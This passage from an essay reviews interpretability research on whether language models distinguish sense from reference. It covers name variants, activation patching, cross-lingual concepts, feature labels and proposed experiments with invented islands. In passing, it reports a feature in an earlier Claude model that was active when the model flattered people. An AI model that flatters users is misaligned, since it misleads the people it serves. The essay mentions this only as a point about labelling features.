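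*ToMBench* (2024) comes closer, with questions about people who mistake one thing for another because it looks, sounds or smells like it, as someone might take an apple-shaped candle for an apple. Models have become much better at tracking people's beliefs in general. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a score that requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5.

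### Lois's ignorance and the model's own concepts

A model could answer every question about Lois Lane correctly without having two ways of thinking about Superman. Suppose a logic exercise states that Ann believes *a* is tall and doesn't know that *a* is *b*. A student can refuse to conclude that Ann believes *b* is tall without knowing anything about *a* or *b*. This shows that the student understands belief reports, but the student has no way of thinking about *a* or *b* beyond the letters themselves.

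The reverse can happen too. Pythia-12B treated David Guetta and Jack Back as if they had different occupations, although the question didn't involve anyone's beliefs. This could reflect two ways of thinking about one man, or only different statistics for two strings. To tell which, researchers would have to test what the model infers from each name. For example, "Clark Kent" should lead it to expect glasses and a newspaper office. Controlling what the model learns about each name would also help, and this is easiest with invented names.

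### Why answers change with the wording

For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often a corpus mentions each name and how often it mentions the entity under any name. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third. For Pythia-12B and standard names, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with total mentions of the entity, but −0.009 with mentions of the particular name. For alternative names, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064. If the model learned about each name separately, only that name's frequency should matter, so it seems to transfer some information between names. But the correlations are small, and texts that often mention a person probably also state the relevant fact more often, which these counts don't measure.

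Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" can change how software splits the name into tokens, yet models handled changes of this kind best. Tokenisation alone therefore does not explain well why they had trouble with pseudonyms and initials. Shared tokens can still interfere with learning. One of Wang and Sun's designs could otherwise reverse facts, but the performance of its deeper models fell to almost zero when 20 entities shared each first or last name.

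Task wording strongly affected the GPT-3.5 results. In one benchmark, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement was 57.9% when Ohmer and colleagues translated only the instructions into German, and 88.5% when they translated only the sentences, so much of the inconsistency came from how the model interpreted the instructions. Nishida and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second wording of each question and found much the same differences between kinds of name, so task wording does not explain those differences.

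GPT-3.5's scores are not a reliable estimate of how current models would do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for researchers to predict their choices by attributing beliefs to them, which was less true of early models.

Some of a model's answers perhaps ought to differ between languages. The philosophers Çağla Çimendereli, Filippo Contesi and Masaharu Mizumoto drafted the Cagliari Statement, which Weinberg (2026) describes in *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*. In the statement, they argue that speakers of different languages naturally disagree in some of their judgments, and that developers who correct a model's answers to match English "suppress legitimate semantic plurality". They call for developers to align models separately for each language, using data on how ordinary speakers use their words.

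A translation may change a question's meaning, which is a serious objection to treating every inconsistency between languages as an error. English "know" covers both knowing a fact and knowing a person, but German uses two verbs for these, *wissen* and *kennen*, so a question about what somebody knows may have no exact equivalent. The objection is much less plausible for questions about a writer's year of birth or the city where a company has its headquarters. Ohmer and colleagues chose such facts because they leave little room for differences in meaning, but the objection could apply to some of their other tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same.

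If the closest words in two languages differ in sense, a model that wrongly treated them as interchangeable would get a perfect score on a test that rewards agreement across languages.

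## Tests on internal states

A model's written answers can't show whether it has one representation of a thing or has learned the same facts separately under each of the thing's names. Researchers have therefore compared a model's internal states when it reads different names, and copied or altered those states to see how its output changes.

### Do mentions of one thing lie together?

The name "Georgia" can refer to a country or an American state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same rugby team. If a model's internal states reflect what names refer to, its states for the two Georgias should lie apart, and its states for the rugby team should lie close together whichever name the text uses. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* on GPT-2, three versions of Llama and Mistral 7B, using about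 164,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities.

These models read from left to right, so the state at a name reflects only what came before it. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the state at the last token of the name in the second copy. They averaged the states for each entity to find its centre and assigned every state to the nearest centre. They then calculated two shares. *P* is the share of states around a centre that belong to the entity most common there, and *Q* is the share of an entity's states that lie nearest to its own centre. The score combines them:

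*F* = 2*PQ* / (*P* + *Q*).

The score equals 1 if the groups never mix. Across all difficulty levels, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names shared by several things and roughly 0.66 to 0.8 on things with several names. Both ranges were well above the scores of static word vectors, which ignore context. In Llama-2 7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, so the model was using the surrounding text to distinguish things with the same name, such as the different Georgias.

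These figures come from states that Sakata and colleagues compressed to 20 dimensions. The compression used the entity labels to find dimensions that separate the entities. As with a probe, a good score shows that the states contain information about the entity, but it doesn't show that the model mainly groups its states by entity. Static word vectors did worse after the same compression, so the compression can't account for the whole result.

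The score measures shared reference and ignores sense. As Sakata and colleagues point out, a model that gave every mention of an entity exactly the same state would score perfectly. Such a model could not share the human senses of both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". We could in principle learn more about sense from the models' failures. All five models did notably worse on entities whose names had little spelling in common. For example, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also went by "Taugrés". Names this different are likely to present a thing differently to people, but a model is also less likely to have learned that they refer to the same thing, and either could explain the low score.

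The grouping appears to affect what a model writes. When Llama-2 7B completed sentences about when organisations were founded or where they have their headquarters, its most common answer for an organisation made up 71% of its answers if the organisation's names were similar, but 39% if they were very different. Another test used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself interprets a state placed in a new prompt. The researchers inserted a mention's state at the "X" in "Does X refer to A or B?", where A and B might be San Diego and San Francisco. With states from early layers, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on entities whose states were well separated, but the correlation was only 0.18.

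### Recovering a name from a state

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can recover a name from a single internal state. They took the state at the last token of the name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and inserted it at the start of a fresh run of the same model. The only other input was a vector they had trained to make the model write out the name. Models wrote the exact name up to 65% of the time, and up to 93% when the fresh run also included the original text, from which they could copy the name.

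As a control, Phi-2, one of the best models, was trained in the same way to recover random three-token sequences. It recovered 9% without the text and 19% with it. The model therefore seems to store a familiar name, but not an arbitrary string, as a unit. A name's frequency in a large corpus of training text mattered more than its length in tokens.

Morand and colleagues counted it as a failure if the state came from "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City", though they recognised that the answer was reasonable. A perfect score would therefore mean that the state preserves which name the text used, which is almost the opposite of what the clustering test rewards. A state could still do well on both tests if it lay near the centre for New York but kept some information about the letters "NYC". The model would then distinguish two names for one city, but possibly only as labels, which is not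 enough for two modes of presentation.

An example from Phi-2 suggests that the model stores more than the wording of a name. Morand and colleagues decoded its states as it processed "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The state at "Lights" yielded "City of Lights" at layer 6, "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 and "Paris" at layer 26. By the last layer, the state at "landmark" yielded "Eiffel Tower". They also found that averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but made it harder to get from a landmark to its country. The information that helps the model spell a name is therefore at least partly different from the information it holds about the thing named.

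If a state represents a thing and not just its name, it should be useful in any question about that thing. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, tested this with pairs such as the software packages SLIB and JDeveloper. They recorded how a model's states changed when JDeveloper replaced SLIB in questions about one topic, such as who developed it, then added this change to a question about another, such as its programming language. They compared the result with the effect of replacing the name in the second question. In two small models, the transferred change reduced the error by 45% and 49% relative to predicting that the replacement had no effect.

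Most of the transferred change was a shift common to both questions. Replacing the name itself should favour "Oracle Corporation" in the developer question and "Java" in the language question, but the transferred change did not reliably reproduce that contrast in the small models. Larger models passed some tests of this contrast. The small models' states seem to carry reusable information about an entity, but how the models use it depends heavily on the question.

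### Concepts and the language of the answer

A state that recorded only a word's form would be of little use for producing the equivalent word in another language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) by patching states between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. One prompt was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time.

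| Layer of the copied state | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without patching |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 onwards | "Book" in Italian |

The model thus determines the output language several layers before it determines which concept to name. When the researchers instead copied the states at the word to be translated, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, so they could also change the concept without changing the output language.

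This still leaves two possibilities. The model might have a single concept of a book that doesn't depend on language, or one version per language and a way of translating between each pair. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over five pairs of languages. If the state for a concept in language *i* is a concept part plus a language part,

**h**ᵢ = **c** + **l**ᵢ,

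then the average still contains **c**. If the versions differ throughout, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the model translated the averaged concept better than a concept taken from one language pair. Five other models showed the same improvement. In Llama 2, averaging over different example translations within one language pair did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages.

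Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Meanings Meet* that some apparent gains of this kind come from choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word rather than from translating better. They applied the method to 398 nouns at 26 stages in the training of the model EuroLLM, and found that shared concept states appear early. They also checked translations by hand. For example, the French word "femme" can mean "woman" or "wife", and the unaided model translated it as "woman" where the dataset's answer was "wife". States from languages that use different words for the two would indicate which meaning was intended.

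The shared states might also be closer to English than to a language-neutral concept. If a model converted both *wissen* and *kennen* into English "know", it would lose a difference in sense that German speakers make. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared ways of identifying the language of the same internal states. Decoding the states directly into words made English look prominent, especially in models trained mostly on English. Comparing the states' positions with those typical of each language made English look less prominent. They conclude that the methods pick up different aspects of the computation, so neither can establish that a model "thinks in English".

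Good translations usually preserve both sense and reference, so the patching results don't show which of the two the state carries, though they are evidence against it being tied to one word form. A more relevant test would check whether a state taken from the German word for "morning star" ever leads the model to write the German word for "evening star". Dumas and colleagues used simple nouns for things that can be pictured, and they acknowledge that they did not study concepts specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

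### A description and the name it leads to

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) examined what a model's states contain after it reads a description but before it produces the name. The study used 200 concrete nouns and three small models. Each noun had a newly written description that avoided the name, along with a paraphrase of that description, and 177 nouns also had a dictionary definition. The prompt gave the description and ended with "This object is called".

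The first measure compared the state at "called" with the model's states for 11 names, the right one and ten others of similar familiarity and length. The name with the most similar state ranked first. A name scores 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on, so random ranking would average

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27.

The second measure was Patchscopes, scored in the same way. For the third, Cárdenas Piepereit patched states from the description into a prompt that described nothing in particular, and measured how much the log-probability of the right name rose compared with patching from other descriptions. A gain of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The table gives results for the newly written descriptions. "Halfway" and "three quarters" refer to how far through the layers the patch was.

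| Measure | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, best layer | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Patchscopes, best layer | 0.287 | 0.351 | 0.298 |
| Patching one position halfway, gain over unrelated descriptions | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Patching one position halfway, gain over a similar object's description | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Patching one position at three quarters, gain over unrelated descriptions | 4.58 | 5.73 | 13.11 |
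| Patching one position at three quarters, gain over a similar object's description | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4.28 |

Similarity gave a strong result, while Patchscopes stayed near chance. Patching a single position did almost nothing halfway through the layers and much more later, when the model is closer to producing the word. Patching every position in the description had a large effect halfway through, with gains of 6.79 to 16.61 over unrelated descriptions across the models and types of description. But this comes close to giving the model the description itself, so some gain was almost guaranteed. The description of a similar object is a better comparison, and the gain over it was only 0.83 to 3.86. Three quarters of the way through Phi-3, the similar object's description worked almost as well as the right one in most cases, which suggests that those states carried more information about the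 object's category than about the particular object.

The state after a description seems to resemble the name's state in more than the word the model is preparing to write. Removing two directions associated with the name's tokens barely reduced the similarity scores, from 0.760 to 0.746 in Qwen2, for example. Decoding the states directly into words also gave near-chance results through most of the middle layers.

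The study also looked at objects that a model could not name even though it could pick out the right description. In Phi-3, the states for a description and its paraphrase matched about as well for these objects as for objects it could name. In SmolLM2, they matched less well, but further checks did not support this difference.

Cárdenas Piepereit declines to draw any conclusion about meaning, and describes the findings as "vehicle-level signals". The vehicle is the pattern of activation, not whatever it may be about. This caution is justified for sense in particular, because the similarity measure tests whether a description's state is closer to the right name than to ten wrong ones. A name and a description could pass whether they share a sense or only a reference. The study's controls are descriptions of different objects, so they test whether the state singles out the right object. To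 test how the object is presented, the controls would have to include a second description that identifies the same object in a different way.

### Moving the objects and reversing the question

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, come closer to changing what a text refers to and how it describes it independently. They gave models a scene with coloured shapes and questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The square is the target, the object whose position the question asks about. The triangle is the anchor, the object that the question measures it against. (They call the anchor the "reference" object, which has nothing to do with Frege's term.)

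Each case has two changed versions. In a location swap, the square and triangle exchange places and the question stays the same. In a role reversal, the scene stays the same and the question becomes whether the triangle is to the left or right of the square. Both changes reverse the right answer. A model that understands the scene and question should answer both the original and the changed case correctly, but many did not. With photographs of real objects, one LLaVA model answered 88.85% of single questions correctly. It got both cases right for 81.03% of role reversals and 78.31% of location swaps. On the simple shapes, two older language models scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and never got both cases right.

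The researchers then tested LLaVA, InternVL and Pixtral, which accept images, with a picture and with a text description of the same scene. They also gave the text to the language model on which each was built. For a location swap, patching worked best at the scene in early layers, at the names of the objects in the question in middle layers, and at the final token in late layers. The model appears to carry information about an object's location to the later mention of that object. For a role reversal, patching the scene could not have had any effect, because the scene comes before the question and its states are identical in both runs.

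To isolate position, Song and colleagues took the states at mentions of objects and subtracted the average state for objects of the same colour and shape. They then averaged what was left for all the objects in each place. This gave one vector for "left", another for "right" and so on. To move an object from place *p* to place *q* inside the model, they steered each token that names it:

**h** → **h** + α(**v**_q − **v**_p).

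They exchanged the positions of both objects in this way without changing the scene or the question.

To isolate role, they took an object's state when it was the target, subtracted its state when it was the anchor in the same scene, and averaged the differences over many objects. An object's role often correlates with whether the question mentions it first, so they also averaged over a second wording, which mentions the anchor first: "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" Adding the resulting direction to the target's state and subtracting it from the anchor's should help the model distinguish the roles. They estimated the direction from simple shapes and then applied it to photographs, or to text describing the photographs, without retraining the models.

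| Model and input | Answers changed by exchanging positions internally, best layer | Both answers right after a role reversal, without → with role steering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, image | 75.0% | 70.6% → 73.9% |
| LLaVA, text | 53.6% | 52.2% → 54.9% |
| LLaVA's language model, text | 47.4% | 38.6% → 43.9% |
| InternVL, image | 93.8% | 96.1% → 96.6% |
| InternVL, text | 87.0% | 78.7% → 80.9% |
| InternVL's language model, text | 65.1% | 46.9% → 50.3% |
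| Pixtral, image | 87.5% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Pixtral, text | 82.3% | 57.8% → 65.7% |
| Pixtral's language model, text | 46.4% | 50.0% → 58.8% |

The position vectors changed far more answers than random directions of the same length, vectors with shuffled position labels, or directions at right angles to the position vectors. Steering against the role direction lowered the models' preference for the right answer more than steering with random directions at right angles to it. Stronger steering lowered that preference further.

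*Slot Machines* (2026) shows why such interventions are needed. It used lists of characters and traits, such as "Alice is warm". Its probing experiments suggested that Alice's trait could also be read from the states at Bob's name, further down the list. But patching those states had almost no effect on whether the model reported the trait, whereas patching the states at Alice's name did affect it. In Song and colleagues' steering experiments, changing the position and role vectors changed the model's answers.

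The experiment covers only left, right, above and below, in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Song and colleagues also measure both interventions by whether the model answers left or right. If they instead asked the model which object is on the left, the answer should change when they exchange positions internally and stay the same when they steer the roles. That result would be more direct evidence that the two vectors have different functions.

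### Is this Frege's distinction?

In the lecture *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) interprets the experiment in Frege's terms. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a model reads and adds to. In his interpretation, the position vector behaves like a property of the referent, because it changes when the scene changes and stays the same when the question's roles are reversed. The role direction behaves like a component of the sense, because it depends on the description and not on the scene. Experimenters can decode and steer each one separately, which he takes as a test of Frege's view that sense and reference are separable.

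Part of this separation comes from how Song and colleagues constructed the vectors. They averaged the position vectors over objects in both roles and obtained the role direction by comparing an object with itself in an unchanged scene. The steering results are more informative because the construction did not guarantee that the model would use either vector.

Paperno calls position a property of the referent, not the referent itself. Across scenes, a square and a circle can both have the position vector for "left", and the same square can have different vectors, so the vector doesn't determine which object a phrase refers to. It records a fact about that object. A vector for the object's colour might also change with the scene and not with the question. Position can also serve as a mode of presentation, as it does for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

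The role direction is a weak counterpart to sense for a different reason. Reversing the roles in Song and colleagues' question changes the right answer, so it changes what the question asks, unlike swapping "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" in an ordinary sentence. The phrase "the blue square" also presents the square in the same way whether it is target or anchor. Paperno could reply that the two correct answers, that the square is left of the triangle and that the triangle is right of the square, describe the same arrangement starting from different shapes. But it is hard to imagine someone who understands both sentences accepting one and doubting the other, so by the criterion of difference they don't clearly differ in sense, whereas "the morning star" and "the evening star" do.

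The role result still counts against the idea that a model's states carry only reference. The model's states for the objects differ in a way that affects the answer, even though the objects and their descriptions stay the same. A model that can represent an object's role in a question has some of what it would need to represent different ways of picking out that object, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

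Elsewhere in the lecture, Paperno cites a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as evidence that models represent senses. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in English and other languages. This looks more like evidence of shared reference. A photograph and an English description present the bridge in different ways, so a feature that responds to both seems to track the bridge itself.

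He also notes that the models trained on images usually did better than the language models they were built from, even when both received only text. He speculates that learning from images improves how a model represents positions and roles, and that the improvement lasts when no images are given. If so, perception could affect the conceptual role of words like "left" in a model without being part of their sense. But the additional training could have helped in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

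### Comparison with human descriptions

Almost all of these experiments compare a model's states with one another or with a correct answer, so they can't show that a model presents things as people do. The exception is another part of Dumas and colleagues' study, in which they averaged concept states over several languages and patched them into a prompt that asked Llama 2 for a definition. They used a separate model to measure how similar the resulting definitions were to those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The definitions from patched states were about as close to BabelNet's as those Llama 2 wrote when it saw the word itself, and sometimes closer.

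This test seems to bear on sense, because a definition gives a way to identify a thing. But the state may only need to indicate which concept to define, since the rest of the network can supply the definition. The scoring also compares each answer with an average of the dictionary's definitions. If one definition describes a knife by its shape and another by its use, an answer of either kind might score well, even though the two present the knife differently.

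Paperno proposes an experiment that would change the presentation more directly. A model has to refer to a red circle in a scene with two other objects. "The circle" is enough if neither of them is a circle, but the model has to say "the red circle" if one is a circle of another colour. The red circle and its position stay the same, so any change in the description comes from the other objects. Researchers could then look for the layer at which the model's states determine which object it will mention, and the layer at which they determine whether it will mention the colour. The two phrases also differ in sense by the criterion of difference, since someone can know that the circle is on the left without knowing whether the red circle is.

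Researchers can compare the results with human behaviour. People often mention a colour that their listener doesn't need, and in 1995 Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published an algorithm that predicts this habit. It considers an object's properties in a fixed order, keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining alternative, and never removes a property that later proves unnecessary. If a model added the same unneeded colours in the same scenes, it would resemble people in how it presents an object. Paperno adds that researchers must first check whether changing the other objects affects the model's descriptions, because if it doesn't, there is no internal difference to look for.

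## How an experiment could separate shared reference from shared sense

Paperno's proposal keeps an object fixed and varies how a model describes it. Researchers could use the same strategy on features they have already labelled "heart" or "Paris". They would first have to address the labels, because researchers usually choose a label without considering how the feature presents what it refers to.

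### What a feature's label leaves open

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few features out of a very large set. They usually label a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common. As with the heart probe, inputs that support the label "has a heart" may support "has a kidney" equally well, so the inputs determine at most what the feature applies to.

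Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn this practice into a definition. For them a concept is a set of data points, and learning a concept means matching that set. If *C* is the set people have in mind and *N* is the set of inputs that activate a feature, the mismatch is

error = μ(*C* Δ *N*),

where *C* Δ *N* contains the data points that belong to one set but not the other, and μ measures their share of the data.

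If the data points are animals, this definition is too coarse to capture sense, because it makes "has a heart" and "has a kidney" a single concept. If they are pieces of text, it can separate "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus", which occur in different texts, but it can also separate "J. M. Coetzee" from "J M Coetzee", which don't differ in sense.

A label can even misdescribe what a feature applies to. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B, looking for features that correspond to the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. The feature for *b* was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it actually responded to something like a *b* near the start. Their rule describing this feature scored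 0.93 out of 1 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

A feature can also affect the output in ways that its inputs don't suggest. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model write about war. Together, its inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". To test labels, they steered a model with the labelled feature and with each of two random ones, then asked another model which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. For one group of Gemma features, labels based on inputs led to the right choice 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on outputs did so 55% or 57% of the time, depending on the method.

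This contrast corresponds to one that Chalmers (2025) draws in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* between two kinds of philosophical theory of content. On the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. On the second, its content depends on how the system uses it. He thinks the first kind works well for perception and the second for abstract concepts such as addition, and that a complete theory will probably need both. When two labels fit the same inputs, as with heart and kidney features, information can't decide between them, but use might. Researchers can look at what the model goes on to infer.

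Chalmers also warns that a feature need not be a concept. Researchers at Anthropic labelled one feature in an earlier Claude model "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered people. But someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery. The feature might be a tendency of the model rather than a representation, in which case it has neither the sense nor the reference of the word "sycophancy". Other features might stand for whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe".

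Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use for both a component of the model and the property it represents. They cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who argued that a popular method, removing the information a probe relies on, can't distinguish the property researchers have in mind from another that accompanies it. Some interventions therefore share the difficulty probes have in telling "has a heart" from "has a kidney".

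### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that researchers coin new words for a model's concepts instead of borrowing human ones. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect even concepts the two seem to share to differ on close inspection. For example, researchers called one unit in an early OpenAI network the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for "machine", would remind researchers that it may differ from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet found. Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word reduces confirmation bias, because people who look for human concepts in a network want to find them.

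They discuss the objection that existing words are enough because researchers can always write a longer description. They accept that this may be possible but think it would be as awkward as having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This reply is about convenience, so it doesn't show that a machine concept has a sense no human phrase could express. Relabelling a feature "heart_M" also leaves the question about sense open, though it avoids assuming that the feature shares the sense of "heart".

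The same group later found a word that a model treats differently than people do. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to Gemma-3-4B and trained only that word's vector, using prompts that asked for "a ___ answer" followed by one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, it gave "lack". They then asked the original model for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

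They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. That may be too strong, since they tested it in only one kind of request, and the models may well use "lack" normally elsewhere. But the result shows that two expressions can have a similar effect in one task even though no competent speaker would think they mean the same thing. An experiment that uses effects to test for shared sense therefore has to compare them across many tasks.

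### Two names for one island

The first experiment would test whether a model can keep two presentations of one thing separate. Researchers invent an island and write two sets of documents about it. In the first, fishermen call it Ostrel and describe a white cliff facing the sea. In the second, pilots call it Denmoor and describe a round lake visible only from the air. Each set also contains ordinary facts that the other omits, such as the name of the island's one village, Pell, which only the fishermen mention. The researchers do this for several hundred islands and train copies of a model on the documents.

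Half of the copies also receive the statement that Ostrel is Denmoor, and the other half do not. A separate control group receives the same descriptions, along with statements that Ostrel and Denmoor are two neighbouring islands. This group is needed because a model might mix up the facts about each name simply because an identity statement puts the names together.

Much of this experiment has a close precedent. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random strings as aliases. They trained the model Pythia on questions that used the aliases and, in separate documents, on statements that said whom each alias stood for. The model answered new questions better with correct statements than with none, so it could combine information across documents. False statements slightly hurt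 its answers, perhaps because of the kind of association that the control group is meant to detect. When the statements put the person's name before the alias, the model was very bad at identifying the person from the alias. The island documents should therefore include both "Ostrel is Denmoor" and "Denmoor is Ostrel".

To measure how well facts carry over, researchers ask for each fact under the name that appeared with it in training and under the other name. They also need a baseline, because some questions have few possible answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model got some questions right about aliases it had never seen. Transfer is then

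*T* = (accuracy under the other name − baseline) / (accuracy under the taught name − baseline).

Suppose a model names the right village 90% of the time when asked about Ostrel and 74% of the time when asked about Denmoor, with a baseline of 10%. These numbers are invented, like all the results for the island and heart experiments below. Transfer is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.80, so four fifths of what the model learned under one name is available under the other. The ratio is only useful if the model has learned the facts. With accuracies of 14% and 12%, transfer would be 0.50, but the differences from the baseline would be too small to trust.

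The experimenters would then ask the model whether Mara, who has read only the fishermen's reports and believes that Ostrel is inhabited, also believes that Denmoor is inhabited. The table gives the predictions for four ways a model might treat the names.

| How the model treats the names | Transfer, identity withheld | Transfer, identity revealed | Transfer, two islands | Swaps the names after "Mara believes that" |
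|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links them but keeps both presentations | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | No |
| Treats them as interchangeable once it links them | Near 0 | High | Near 0 | Yes |
| Never links them | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | No |
| Confuses similar islands whatever it reads | High | High | High | Yes |

Like the student in the logic exercise about Ann, a model could answer correctly about Mara just by following a rule about belief reports. So the experimenters should also ask separately whether Mara would recognise the island from the deck of a ship and from a plane. To answer these questions correctly, the model must use information about the cliff and the lake, not just the two labels.

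Experimenters should check separately that the model can keep a belief apart from the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a suitable test. A short text states, in random order, what colour someone believes an object is and what colour it really is, and the model has to complete a sentence about one or the other. A model that fails this test will probably fail with Mara too, and its failure with Mara would then not be evidence about sense.

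### When facts fail to carry over

Low transfer after the model has read the identity is hard to interpret, because the model may just be bad at combining facts. To say which village is on Denmoor, it has to combine the fact that Denmoor is Ostrel with the fact that Ostrel's village is Pell. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as whom Russ married and where that person was born. The models recalled the individual facts but did no better than chance at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out any reasoning.

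The same models did much better when they could reason in writing. Models could also combine the facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. None of these changes affects the sense of a name, so the original failure was not evidence of a difference in sense. The island experiment needs the same variations. If transfer is 0.05 when the identity appears only in the training documents but 0.80 when the prompt repeats it, the model has trouble combining facts, not treating the two names as names for one island.

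Models could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training without writing out the steps. Researchers might use a real island under a new name for this, but then they couldn't control what the model had read about it. They should also compare islands only with other islands. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that the best models it tested combined over 80% of pairs of known facts when the link between them was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Newer models may do better, which is a reason to measure this ability in each model before interpreting its transfer.

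The names also need controls, because "Denmoor" may remind a model of Denmark or Dartmoor. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares random identifiers with invented place names such as "Bergadena", built from "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". The invented names are meant to overlap with what the model already knows, and the more they overlapped, the more earlier knowledge the model forgot when trained on facts about them. The island experiment should use both kinds of name, mention each name equally often, and exchange "Ostrel" and "Denmoor" in half of the document sets, so that no result depends on one string. Since Nishida and colleagues found large differences between spelling variants and pseudonyms, a few islands should have two names that differ only in an accent or a full stop. If the model is as unlikely to swap those after "Mara believes that" as it is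 to swap "Ostrel" and "Denmoor", it is responding to spelling.

Activation patching could then show whether one internal state carries both the island and a presentation of it. After the model has learned the identity, researchers replace its state at "Denmoor" with its state at "Ostrel" in two prompts, one about the island's village and one about what the reports under this name mainly describe. If the state carries both, the village should stay the same but "lake" should change to "cliff". A state from a different island should change both answers. This experiment would go beyond the clustering test of Sakata and colleagues, which measures only shared reference.

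Even a complete success wouldn't solve the catalogue clerk's problem, because the experiment doesn't compare either presentation with a person's. Researchers could give the same documents to people and compare their answers with the model's, but a test using new names for an invented island would provide little evidence about whether the model's existing concepts match ours.

### Steering a feature for hearts

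In the second experiment, researchers search a model's existing features for one that is active for every animal with a heart in a large test set and inactive for animals such as sponges and jellyfish, which have neither hearts nor kidneys. The animals with hearts should all be vertebrates. Insects have a kind of heart but no kidneys, so including them could reveal a difference in what the feature applies to, and the experiment is meant to compare presentations after matching reference.

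They then describe an invented animal, the dorrin, without mentioning its organs, and steer the model by adding the feature wherever the name occurs. Some of the questions they ask are about circulation, such as whether a blocked vessel would cut off oxygen to part of the animal's body, and others are about filtering waste, such as whether poisons would build up in its blood if an organ failed. None of the questions contains the word "heart" or "kidney", because steering might only make one of those words more likely.

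The experiment could use a control from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who compared each feature with random ones and adjusted the steering strength so that every feature changed the model's next-word predictions by the same amount. Without that adjustment, a feature could seem to matter more only because the experimenters had added more of it.

Suppose the model answers yes to half of the questions in each set without steering, and that with steering it answers yes to 84% of the questions about circulation and 56% of those about waste. The feature's role is then closer to that of "has a heart" than to that of "has kidneys". If the figures with steering are instead 80% and 79%, there are at least two explanations. The feature might stand for being a vertebrate, which would make both kinds of answer likely. Or it might stand for having a heart, and the model might infer from this that the dorrin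 has kidneys, as a biologist would.

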